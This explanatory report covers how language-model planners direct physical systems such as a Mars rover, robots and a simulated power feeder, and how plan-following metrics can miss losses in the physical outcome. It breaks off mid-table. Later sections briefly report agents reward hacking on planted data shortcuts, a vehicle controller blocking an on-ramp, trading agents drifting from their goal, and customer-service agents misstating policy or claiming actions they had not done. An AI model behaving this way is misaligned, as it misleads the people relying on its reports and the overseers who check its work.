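# Evaluating language-model planners that direct physical systems: agreement with the plan and loss in the physical outcome

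## How a language model directs a physical process through code

A language model is software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Its output has to pass through other programs to drive a robot, align a laser or lower the load on a power line. In a growing number of systems, the model picks a plan, and ordinary code calculates the numbers, sends the commands and reads the instruments. The model is called the planner, and the code that turns its plan into commands is called the executor.

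Anyone who runs such a system needs to know whether the planner is doing a good job, but this is hard to judge. Even if the planner names a sensible plan and the executor follows it exactly, the voltage on the line can still end up lower than it needed to be. So it helps to know first which parts of the outcome the planner influenced.

### From request to physical result

In December 2025, for example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the models analysed orbital images and terrain slopes, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. The engineers ran the drive commands through a software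 replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres two days later. The laboratory's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

One reason to leave so much of the work to code is speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to robots in several ways, from setting motor torques directly to steering a pretrained controller that handles the gait. Real-time control of a legged robot's joints would need roughly 83 commands a second, but the models managed only 0.2 to 0.4, even without step-by-step reasoning, so the simulator was paused between calls. Even with the pauses, the models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, though they could complete navigation tasks through the pretrained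 controller. The choice of robot and of control method affected the scores as much as the choice of model did.

Arithmetic is another reason to have a language model work through code. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a wrong power-flow figure from a language model reads as fluently as a right one. They propose that the model interpret the request and call the tools, a trusted solver do the computing, and a verification step check the result before an operator sees it. In their electric-vehicle charging case, an agent built this way matched the mathematical optimum and cut the shortfall in energy delivered to cars by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a model working alone.

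Sometimes the model also writes the executor. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer that lets AI agents operate microscopes, liquid-handling machines, robot arms and lasers with simple commands such as "read" and "write". During testing, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam's position with a camera, and repeated this until it could write a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra, a quantum computer maker, had an agent develop a controller that recovers a laser's frequency lock 99.3% of the time without human help.

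The chain gets longer when the system has to ask people for something. In the simulated power network of de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, customers can refuse a request to use less electricity. Stripped of its time indices, their description of the chain has four steps:

m = ρ(s, g)

p = E_m(s, g)

a ~ B(p, h)

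s′ = F(s, a)

A selector ρ takes the system's state s and the objective g and returns a planning mode m. The executor for that mode, E_m, produces a detailed policy p, which specifies whom to ask and for how much. Each participant responds with an action a, drawn at random (marked by the tilde) with odds that depend on the policy and the participant's own history h. Physics, F, combines all the actions into the next state s′. A language model can choose the mode and supply settings for the executor. It has some influence on participants' actions through the wording of the request, but none on how the physics combines those actions.

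### The four planning modes

A planning mode sets when a planner commits to a plan, whether it revises the plan, and whether it splits the job up or compares alternatives. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four modes, which de Curtò and de Zarzà also use. A Saturday of errands can illustrate them, with stops at the post office, the pharmacy, a hardware shop and the supermarket, all before lunch.

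In predefined mode, you write out the route before you leave and stick to it, even if the post office is shut. In sequential mode, you also start with a route, but after each stop you revise the rest based on how things went. In hierarchical mode, you split the job into parts, such as one list for the town centre and another for the retail park, perhaps with a different family member handling each. In search mode, you sketch several complete routes, estimate how long each would take, and choose the best.

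Oota and colleagues take the idea from research on human planning. People tend to use a routine for a familiar task, work through a structured but unfamiliar one step by step, break a long one into subgoals, and weigh alternatives when they are unsure.

Search changes most between software and physical settings. In the software and web tasks that Oota and colleagues study, the search executor carries out every candidate plan separately, and a judge with a scoring rubric picks the best run. This works when the environment can be reset between runs. A real power line can't be reset, so in the electricity simulation the search executor tests its candidates on a forecast and issues only the one that performs best. If the forecast is wrong, the executor may choose a worse plan.

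A mode determines how the plan is made, but not what the errands are, what the budget is or what counts as a good Saturday.

### A simulated power line

Demand response means asking electricity customers to use less when the network is under strain. De Curtò and de Zarzà simulate 24 hours of demand response on one feeder, the local line that supplies a group of customers. The feeder has 40 participants, ten on each of its four branches. All are prosumers, which are households or firms that both consume and produce electricity, for instance with solar panels.

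The operator should keep the feeder's import from the wider grid to no more than 1.1 megawatts (MW) and its voltage at or above 0.95 per unit (pu), or 95% of its nominal value. Cooling raises demand, solar output falls in the afternoon, and without intervention the feeder breaks these limits during eight hours of the day.

Import and voltage need somewhat different remedies. Import is a total, so in this simplified model a kilowatt saved anywhere on the feeder lowers it by the same amount. Voltage drops more along a stretch of cable the more power that stretch carries. A kilowatt saved at the far end of a branch therefore helps more than one saved near the substation, because it reduces the power carried by every stretch in between. At the resistance in the simulation, 100 extra kilowatts through one segment lower the voltage by roughly 0.002 pu.

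A separate program calculates the voltages with a simplified linear form of DistFlow, a standard set of equations for branching lines. It uses what the prosumers did, regardless of what the planner requested or predicted. This makes it an external evaluator, which is a check on the physical result that does not rely on the planner's words or records. The separation is imperfect because the search executor uses the same power-flow model to compare its candidates.

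### What the model decides

The planner in the feeder experiments is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024. It receives a short summary that includes the hour, the stress on the feeder, the forecast import, the previous minimum voltage and how well people have complied recently. It returns a typed policy, which is a record with fixed fields for the mode, the rule for whom to target, the intensity of the request, the theme of the message, and a few settings such as the number of candidates in a search or the event that triggers replanning. Code clips any value outside the permitted range and catches records that make no sense, such as a search with only one candidate.

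The model does not solve the power flow, calculate how many kilowatts to request from each household, or decide what any household does. None of its free-form text is converted directly into a kilowatt command. In one variant its role is even smaller, because code first scores all four modes and the model may only adjust the scores within a cap. In forced-mode runs, the experimenters fix the mode and the model makes no planning choice.

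For every hour with a dispatch, the model also writes the two or three sentences that go out to customers with the request. Then, for a sample of 40% of the targeted prosumers, another call to the model estimates how far the message would shift each prosumer's willingness to cut back.

That odd-looking arrangement has a history. In an earlier paper, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, explain that language models asked to play the household outright agree to almost everything, whatever the condition of the grid. They therefore compute a base probability of cooperating from the household's temperament, its past experience and its neighbours' behaviour. The model can shift this by at most 0.30 in either direction, and the household's resistance weakens the shift:

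probability of cooperating = base + shift × (1 − resistance)

Code also keeps the result between 0.02 and 0.98. Suppose two households both start at 0.50 and receive the most persuasive message the model can register. An "idealist" with a resistance of 0.15 rises to 0.755, while a "skeptic" with a resistance of 0.55 rises to 0.635.

In that earlier simulation of 30 households, cooperation reached 33.3% by the end with structured messages, compared with 28.0% with no messages and 27.0% with free-form messages. The wording therefore had a small effect, at least among simulated households. The method is somewhat circular because the same model writes an appeal and estimates its effect. The cap on the shift keeps this estimate from outweighing all other factors, but it can't make the estimate accurate for real customers.

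The model's "plan" is therefore only a choice of one of four coded procedures and values for some parameters. De Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge that their forced-mode comparisons evaluate the coded executors, not plans that a language model composed. A stronger model would still fill in the same fields, though it might do so better.

### The dispatch at hour 17

De Curtò and de Zarzà use hour 17 of the uncontrolled day to illustrate one full pass through the system. In that hour the feeder imports 1.644 MW, which is 544 kW over the cap, and the lowest voltage is 0.9344 pu, which is 0.0156 pu below the floor.

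The planner reads the summary and might return a record with four entries: search as the mode, high-load customers as the target, four candidates, and no replanning. The search executor then builds complete schedules that differ in which customers they target and how large a reduction they request. It runs each schedule through the forecast power flow and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. This produces the directives, each a request to one participant to reduce its load by a stated amount.

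The model then writes the message from the theme, the hour and the size of the excess. For each sampled prosumer, a further prompt describes the person's character, the requested reduction, what the neighbours are doing and how recent rounds went, and the model returns a shift in that person's willingness. Code adds the shift to the base probability and draws at random whether the prosumer complies. The power-flow calculation then uses the resulting cuts to compute import, voltage and cost.

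When de Curtò and de Zarzà ran each mode on the same five simulated days, prosumers delivered between 53% and 55% of the power requested in every mode. At that rate, clearing an excess of 544 kW requires requesting about 1,000 kW. The target rule also matters. Targeting high-load customers is an obvious way to reduce import, but that entry in the record doesn't guarantee that they live where the voltage is lowest.

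### The objective J

All four executors work towards the same objective, which also serves as the final score:

J = kWh over the cap + 4000 × summed voltage shortfall + 0.25 × kWh curtailed

A lower score is better. The first term counts the energy that the feeder imports above its cap, so an hour at 544 kW over the cap adds 544 points. The second term adds up how far the voltage falls below 0.95 pu. These shortfalls are tiny numbers, so the score multiplies them by 4000, and a shortfall of 0.01 pu adds as many points as 40 kWh over the cap. The third term penalizes curtailment, the electricity that customers gave up, because otherwise a controller could score well by switching off every customer.

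If nobody acts at hour 17, the import term is 544 points and the location with the lowest voltage adds about 62 (4000 × 0.0156). If customers cut exactly 544 kWh, the import term falls to zero, the curtailment term is 136, and the voltage term depends on where along the feeder the cuts were made. Any further cut adds a quarter of a point per kilowatt-hour and is worthwhile only if it raises the voltage somewhere still below the floor.

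The weights reflect the benchmark's priorities, and de Curtò and de Zarzà do not present them as real economic costs. When they rescored finished runs with the voltage and curtailment weights halved and doubled, the set of best modes changed in at most 5 of 144 scenarios. This suggests that the ranking of the modes is not very sensitive to those weights. It is weaker evidence of how the executors would behave under other priorities, because none of them replanned with the new weights. Because J is a single score, a day can get worse on voltage and still score better overall if import falls far enough.

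### What language models direct in late 2026

Llama-3.3 is now an old model, and newer models direct more than a choice among four coded procedures. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, though no model could reliably load a dishwasher. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of any dedicated robot-control system, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Electricity companies are moving more carefully. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes uses such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, and reports that outputs nobody can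 audit are holding back wider use.

A score like the humanoid's 61 depends on more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system: the model, the software around it, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the job. GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice episodes per task and kept the notes and code it wrote during them. Without these, the score might well be different. From research published through August 2026, Zhu and Cai judged that robots and automated laboratories had shown they can work within bounds, but not that they can run reliably unattended.

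### Task success and plan-following

Most evaluations of agents measure task success. Artificial Analysis grades the humanoid on the state of the scene at the end of each episode. In the shelf task, a box must rest on the target shelf with the robot's hands away from it. For pour-over coffee, at least 150 ml of water must go through the dripper and at most 5% may spill. Partial progress earns partial credit. Such criteria have the advantage of checking the scene itself, but they cover only what their designers thought to include. The coffee criterion counts spills, but the shelf criterion, as stated, would pass a robot that knocked over a lamp on the way. Task success is a poor measure for demand response, because the day ends whatever the controller does. It is more useful to measure how far the feeder went outside its limits, and for how long.

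The other common measure is plan-following, which compares what the system did with what the planner declared. Oota and colleagues use it alongside task success because an agent can succeed without following a deliberate plan, whether by a wasteful route, memorisation or luck. They check whether the agent's actions complete the declared steps and whether the steps happen in the declared order. For the feeder, the corresponding measure is mode agreement, which compares the mode that ran with the mode the planner declared and equals 1.0 when they always match. Mode agreement measures only the procedure. When de Curtò and de Zarzà deliberately made the code target the wrong customers and request less from them, mode agreement stayed at 1.0 while the summed voltage shortfall grew to 2.68 times its earlier level.

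## What agreement with a declared plan measures

Mode agreement is one of several quantities called plan-following, and a run can score well on one and badly on another. In the Saturday errands example, suppose you write a fixed route: post office, pharmacy, hardware shop, supermarket. You absent-mindedly go to the pharmacy first, double back to the post office, buy the groceries and run out of time for the hardware shop. Mode agreement is perfect because you never revised the list, so the mode that ran was still the predefined one. But you made the stops in the wrong order and completed only three of the four. The quality of the route itself is a separate matter, which depends on things like when the hardware shop closes.

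In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) defined two of these quantities in the form that later work uses. Plan adherence is the extent to which an agent's actions carry out its stated plan. Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal, regardless of what happens afterwards. They note that an agent can follow a plan strictly and still not fulfil the user's request. Oota and colleagues use both measures alongside plan-order faithfulness, their check on the order of the steps. Mode agreement is coarser than any of these because it ignores individual steps.

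### Plans as text and plans as code

Oota and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks under three conditions. In the baseline, the model works without a plan in a loop called ReAct, in which it reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and starts again. In Plan+ReAct, the model first picks one of the four modes and writes a plan, which is added to the prompt of the same loop, but the loop doesn't have to follow it. In Planning-as-Routing, the model names a mode and a fixed rule hands the task to an executor written for that mode, so the plan's structure determines what the program does next.

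The tasks come from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a text-based simulator, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in software projects. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, mostly with three random seeds each and a limit of 24 actions per task. None of the tasks involves physical equipment, so the results apply to a power line only by analogy.

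Plan+ReAct is the condition in which the agent has a plan but is free to ignore it. Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based verifier to measure how often it does. The program removes any part of the plan that doesn't call for an action. For each remaining step, it uses benchmark-specific rules to look for an action of the right kind on the right object. The agent may take extra actions in between, but the plan counts as preserved only if every step the program can score has a match and the matches occur in the declared order.

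In one example, the plan is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent goes to one countertop, finds nothing useful, takes the mug from a second countertop, and then follows the rest of the plan. Under the rules, the detour carries no penalty.

The verifier does not check whether an action worked, so a failed command can still count as a match for a step. In another example, an agent enters "put pillow 1 on sofa 1" and then immediately "move pillow 1 to sofa 1", presumably because the first command had no effect. Oota and colleagues use a separate measure, task success, for the effects of actions.

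These are the shares of Plan+ReAct runs that preserved the declared plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On the first three benchmarks, between 12.1% and 44.6% of runs kept to the plan. The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma-4's result on SWE-bench. The range was higher on WebArena, at 42.2% to 67.9%.

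Agents preserved longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step in its place would preserve 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The observed drop is steeper, so other factors probably contribute, such as the action limit or a growing history of results that makes the plan harder to find.

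Plan length also complicates the comparison between modes. On ALFWorld, agents preserved hierarchical plans 0.8% to 11.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% to 49.4% for sequential plans. But the hierarchical plans averaged nine or ten steps and the sequential plans four or five, so some of the gap may come from length rather than mode.

This scoring also fits sequential plans poorly. Sequential mode exists so that the planner can revise the remaining steps, but the verifier, as Oota and colleagues describe it, checks the agent against the original list. An agent that sensibly skips the post office because it is shut has therefore failed to preserve the plan. Search plans fit even less well, since they list competing alternatives that an agent should not carry out one after another. Oota and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the search figures with the rest.

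### Whether people agree that a plan survived

To validate the verifier, two annotators independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. Both values are low, but they are close to the 0.35 that the annotators reached with each other.

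So the verifier is about as good as a second person at judging whether a run followed the plan. The annotators gave the same verdict on 71% of the runs, compared with about 55% expected by chance. The judgment itself is difficult, because reasonable people disagree about whether a free-form run with detours, retries and half-finished steps still followed the plan.

Careful readers differ on nearly three runs in ten, so a gap such as 27.4% against 23.7% is too small to mean much. Their disagreement is much less likely to explain the fall from nearly half to almost nothing as plans get longer. The check also covered only ALFWorld, where actions are short stock phrases, and matching steps to edits in a large codebase may well be harder.

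### Agreement by construction

Oota and colleagues say that the executors in the routing condition enforce the declared structure by design, and therefore leave them out of their preservation rates. The hierarchical executor is programmed to walk down the declared tree and dispatch each unit in turn, and its dispatch log is proof of the order.

Full structural agreement from a purpose-built executor is a property of the executor's design. Comparing it with the 27.4% agreement of an unconstrained agent therefore doesn't show that the model has become more faithful to its plans. The model may tend to deviate as much as before, but the code now prevents it from doing so.

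The same is true of the mode agreement of 1.0 on the simulated feeder. De Curtò and de Zarzà kept the sequential executor fixed when they injected their targeting fault, so the fault could not affect the agreement score. The score was bound to be 1.0 in every row of the results, and the experiment did not test it.

Such a score is still useful as a software test. If the dispatching code sent a search plan to the sequential executor, or another component silently overrode the declared mode, agreement would drop below 1.0 and an engineer would know where to look. An operator should want the check to pass, but can infer little about the voltage from a pass.

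### Completing the steps and writing a good plan

The share of completed steps is a real measurement for most modes, since even a purpose-built executor can run out of time, but it is a poor guide to success. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed 100% of its planned steps and fixed about 40% of the bugs with the sequential executor, while with the hierarchical executor it completed 16% of its steps and fixed about 44% of the bugs.

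Much of that contrast comes from how the plans are written. The hierarchical plans had nearly 14 steps per bug, of which the agent completed about two within its budget, while the sequential plans had fewer than four. The sequential executor also rewrites the remaining plan as it goes. Oota and colleagues' instructions for judging adherence are to compare a revised run with the revised plan, so a step the planner drops doesn't count as missed. That probably explains much of the perfect score. An agent can therefore raise its adherence by planning fewer steps or deciding on them later in the run.

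Plan quality scores barely predicted whether the agent succeeded on ALFWorld. A language model judge sees only the goal, the available tools and the written plan, and gives scores from 0 to 3 for criteria such as missing steps, sensible tools and logical order. Across all modes, models and seeds, the correlation between these scores and success never exceeded 0.181 in either direction, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

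Higher average plan scores also didn't correspond to higher success rates. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, but search solved far more tasks. The plans used in the generic loop also averaged 2.84, and that loop had the lowest success rate.

Good planning may still matter despite this weak correlation, because most plans scored well above 2, and a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The judging is also noisy. In tests by Jia and colleagues with a different model as judge, plan quality was the least reproducible of their six scores. Repeated judgements of the same run had an agreement coefficient of 0.628 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.827 for plan adherence, and the correlation with human scores was 0.672, compared with 0.917. But correcting for noise of that size would, very roughly, raise a correlation of 0.18 only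 to about 0.23. How well a plan reads is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work, at least among plans that are already competent.

### A compliance score for software repair

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, avoid some of these problems by setting the plan themselves and looking only at broad phases. Their agents repair bugs, and the standard instructions prescribe four phases: navigation (N), finding and reading the relevant files; reproduction (R), writing a test that triggers the bug; patch (P), editing the code; and validation (V), testing the repair. A program labels each action with a phase, turning a run into a string of letters. New tests count as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it.

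They then compute three fractions and combine them:

phase compliance (PPC) = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ phases in the plan

order compliance (POC) = largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ phases in the plan

phase fidelity (PPF) = phases in the plan ÷ (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase that occur)

plan compliance (PC) = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

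One of their example runs begins with four steps of reproduction, before the agent has read the code. Navigation first appears at step 5, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. For the plan N-R-P-V, the first occurrences are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. All four phases occur, so PPC is 1. The longest increasing part of that list is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so POC is 0.75. If the run contains nothing outside the plan, PPF is 1 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91.

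Another agent reads some files, patches the code and submits the patch without testing it. It carries out two of the plan's four phases, so PPC is 0.5. POC, the order score, also divides by the full length of the plan, so it is 0.5, and the overall score is 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers both PPC and POC, while doing phases in the wrong order lowers only POC. Neither of these two runs fixed its bug.

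Repeating phases does not lower the score. An agent that reads, reproduces the bug, patches, tests, patches again and tests again scores a perfect 1, which seems right, since going back to fix a corner case is good practice. But one careless test counts as much as a thorough set of tests, and so does a test of the wrong behaviour.

The labelling itself is very reliable. Two authors labelled 320 actions by hand, and agreement among their labels and the program's had a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.99. This is not directly comparable with the 0.35 between Oota and colleagues' annotators, because identifying an action as a file edit is much easier than judging whether a whole run followed a plan. Liu and colleagues use formulas to define what counts as following the plan.

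### Does following the plan help?

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a framework that lets a language model work on a codebase, with four older models and eight versions of the plan. Under the standard plan, successful runs were more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). Successful runs were also more compliant for DeepSeek-V3, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were more compliant, though this too could be chance (p = 0.285).

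GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was also more likely to fail. This plausibly explains the reversal, because the difference in difficulty can make following the plan look harmful even when it helps. Any comparison of compliant and non-compliant runs has this problem, including the two that came out as expected.

Changing the plan tests its influence better than scoring compliance does. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they mostly worked through similar phases anyway. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although that model had complied least with the plan. A plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely, and a compliance score misses this effect.

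Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from one version of the plan and the validation phase from another. Overall, success fell more with these incomplete plans than with no plan, but the effect varied by model. Without the validation phase, GPT-5 mini's success fell sharply, while DeepSeek-V3's fell only a little. DeepSeek-R1's success collapsed partly because it produced malformed commands on 349 of 497 bugs when the reproduction phase was missing, so its results are weak evidence about planning.

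Compliance scores did not reflect this, because the agent followed the worse plan very well. Under the plan without reproduction, GPT-5 mini scored 0.95 for both phases and order, in successful and failed runs alike.

Even the standard plan sometimes hurt performance. Each model fixed some bugs without a plan but not with the standard one, and a number of these results held up over repeated runs. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent following the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept adjusting its patch to pass it. Without the instruction to write a test, it skipped that step and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that some of those patches came from memory, since the bugs may have been in the models' training data.

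Agents also overrode some instructions. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small mostly kept reproducing the bug first, and its order score dropped to between 0.71 and 0.75. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, even though compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be used as a signal about the process, not as a target to maximise. Their results support this well. A low score is a reason to inspect a run, though a high score does not rule out problems.

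### What plan-following measures are good for

The best argument for caring about plan structure is that enforcing it can raise task success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 48% of tasks when the plan was only text in the prompt and 92% with the search executor, the best of Oota and colleagues' four executors. The search executor uses a judge to pick from about three candidate runs per task, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts. Extra attempts can't explain most of it, though, because the plain loop reached only 53% when the same judge picked from three attempts. The hierarchical executor, which doesn't rely on repeated attempts, reached 84%.

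Elsewhere the gains were smaller. When the model chose the mode itself, its success on ALFWorld was 72%. On software repair the best executor raised DeepSeek-V4 from 36% to 44%, and on Mind2Web it did no better than the loop with no plan, at about 6%. These results are good evidence for building a plan's structure into code, but much weaker evidence for the agreement score, because every executor gets a perfect score by design. That includes the predefined executor, which solved only 56% of the household tasks.

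Measures of process also detect successes that owe a lot to luck. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 software-repair runs that had passed their tests. For each task, they merged other successful runs into a branching map of known good routes and scored how well a run's steps and their order fitted the map. They classed 10.7% of the passes as lucky. In these runs, the agent had retried blindly, broken things that worked before, skipped verification or jumbled the phases. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model, and ranking the models by quality of process instead of pass rate moved some by as many as five places. The exact share depends on their cutoff of 47 points out of 100, and a sound but unusual repair may lose points too.

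Blind retries matter more for physical systems than for software. Rerunning a test suite takes a few seconds. On a feeder, a retry means another round of requests to households, and with a laser or a robot arm, the first failed attempt may already have caused damage. An agent that succeeds in a simulator by retrying blindly is therefore a bad candidate for equipment that nobody can reset.

Checking adherence can also find the most harmful mistakes. Jia and colleagues sorted 281 errors that experts had marked in a research agent's runs. Of these, 65 involved plan adherence, and the experts had rated 52 of those as high-impact. Only 14 involved plan quality, three of them high-impact. In that system, serious errors involved departures from the plan far more often than bad plans.

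Some skipped steps don't affect the outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports cases in which an agent ignored a mandatory calculator and did the arithmetic in its running text. One of the sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so an outcome score would not penalize the skipped step. The calculator is mandatory because the agent may get another sum wrong, and a wrong sum reads just as smoothly as a correct one.

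Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found much larger numbers in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the benchmark's reported successes involved a violation, such as the agent misstating the company's policy or claiming to have done something it had not. The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, and a manual review found faults in the benchmark itself.

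Cao and colleagues also distinguish the structure of an agent's actions from their content. Ordinary checks of an agent's run cover only structure, meaning whether it used the right tools in the right order with the right parameters. In customer service, content means whether the agent passed on correct data and applied the correct policy. Of the measures above, mode agreement, step order and phase compliance cover only structure. On the feeder, the content is which customers receive a directive and how large a cut it requests.

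## How a declared plan can be followed while its objective is lost

Suppose the planner declares sequential mode for the feeder, and the executor draws up a schedule, monitors customers' responses and revises the remaining hours. But a bug sends the requests to customers beside the substation, where using less power barely raises the voltage at the far end of the branch. The executor passes every check that it followed the declared mode, even though the voltage at the far end stays too low.

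This is a case of objective substitution, in which a system pursues a goal other than the intended one while following the declared procedure. "Pursues" here describes only behaviour. The actions of buggy code can fit another goal, such as sending a reasonable number of requests, better than they fit the goal of protecting the voltage. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, take the same approach to language-model agents in a trading simulation, examining what the agents buy and sell without making claims about what happens inside the model.

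*OptArgus* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a mistake that language models make when they turn a problem described in words into mathematics. The model replaces the intended measure with a related one that isn't equivalent, for instance by minimising the total length of all delivery routes when the task was to keep the longest route as short as possible. Say two vans could drive either 9 hours and 1 hour, or 6 hours each. A solver that correctly minimises the total will choose 9 and 1, because 10 is less than 12, but the task calls for 6 and 6.

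### Neighbouring failures

In objective substitution, an agent follows the planned procedure but loses the goal. This differs from failing to carry out the plan, which often happened in the generic loop that Oota and colleagues tested. An agent that drops its plan may still be working towards the right goal, and may even have dropped the plan for that reason. Oota and colleagues also describe agents that faithfully execute a plan poorly suited to the task. These agents keep the goal but choose a poor way to reach it.

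A system can also be given a bad objective and pursue it exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated agent that controls a fleet of autonomous vehicles merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent learns to block the on-ramp, so the highway traffic keeps its top speed and the cars behind the blockage never get on.

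*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such mistakes into misweighting (the right considerations with the wrong weights), ontological misspecification (a different measure for the same concept) and scope misspecification (a measure that covers only part of the relevant domain). Using speed to stand in for commute time looks like an ontological mistake. On the feeder, setting J's voltage weight far too low would be misweighting, and an executor that then neglected the voltage would be following J correctly. In the traffic case, the system scores very well on the written measure, so someone has to question the measure itself. When a system has replaced its objective with another, the written measure may be sound, and calculating the score from the physical result will expose the problem.

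One possible cause of objective substitution is what machine-learning researchers call goal misgeneralization. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), it occurs when a trained model can achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in line with a different goal. This can happen even if the designers specified the goal correctly. Another possible cause is a coding error.

Gaming a score is different because the agent gets a higher score than its work deserves. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a single user, and each user has an offset that the other data can't predict. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's average instead of relying on the general pattern. This raises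 its public score but doesn't help on a hidden test with new users.

Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, the usual term for this kind of gaming. An explicit instruction to avoid it lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. In the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between the hidden and public tests was 1.0 for the runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.01 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show the typical pattern, in which a good public result disappears on new data. In the feeder experiment described below, J gets worse, so the experiment isn't an example of J being gamed.

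Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. Arike and colleagues told agents to manage a stock portfolio for profit or for low emissions, then exposed them to news and emails that favoured the other goal. One of their scores measures how far the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks falls below its level in a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt stated the profit goal briefly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, though a more forceful prompt reduced these scores considerably.

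In this test, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when newer models continued from the history of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, several adopted its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

Drift is defined by its timing, so it can overlap with objective substitution. A trading agent that keeps to its declared quarterly routine while its purchases gradually shift towards the wrong goal shows both. Substitution can also be complete from the first hour, as in the most severe version of the feeder experiment.

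### The fault experiment

In their fault experiment, de Curtò and de Zarzà simulate a dishonest aggregator, a firm that pools the flexibility of many electricity customers and deals with the grid on their behalf. An honesty setting h runs from 1 to 0, and the fault occurs at each planning decision with probability 1 − h. When it occurs, code replaces the chosen customers with others whose location has little effect on voltage, and cuts the requested reduction to 60% of its original size.

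The executor stays in sequential mode throughout, and the language model only writes the messages and estimates how persuasive they are. De Curtò and de Zarzà ran the experiment with five random seeds, so for each seed they could compare days with the fault to days without it.

| Measure | No fault (h = 1) | Fault at every decision (h = 0) | Raw p-value | Holm-corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
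| Mode agreement | 1.0 | 1.0 | none | none |
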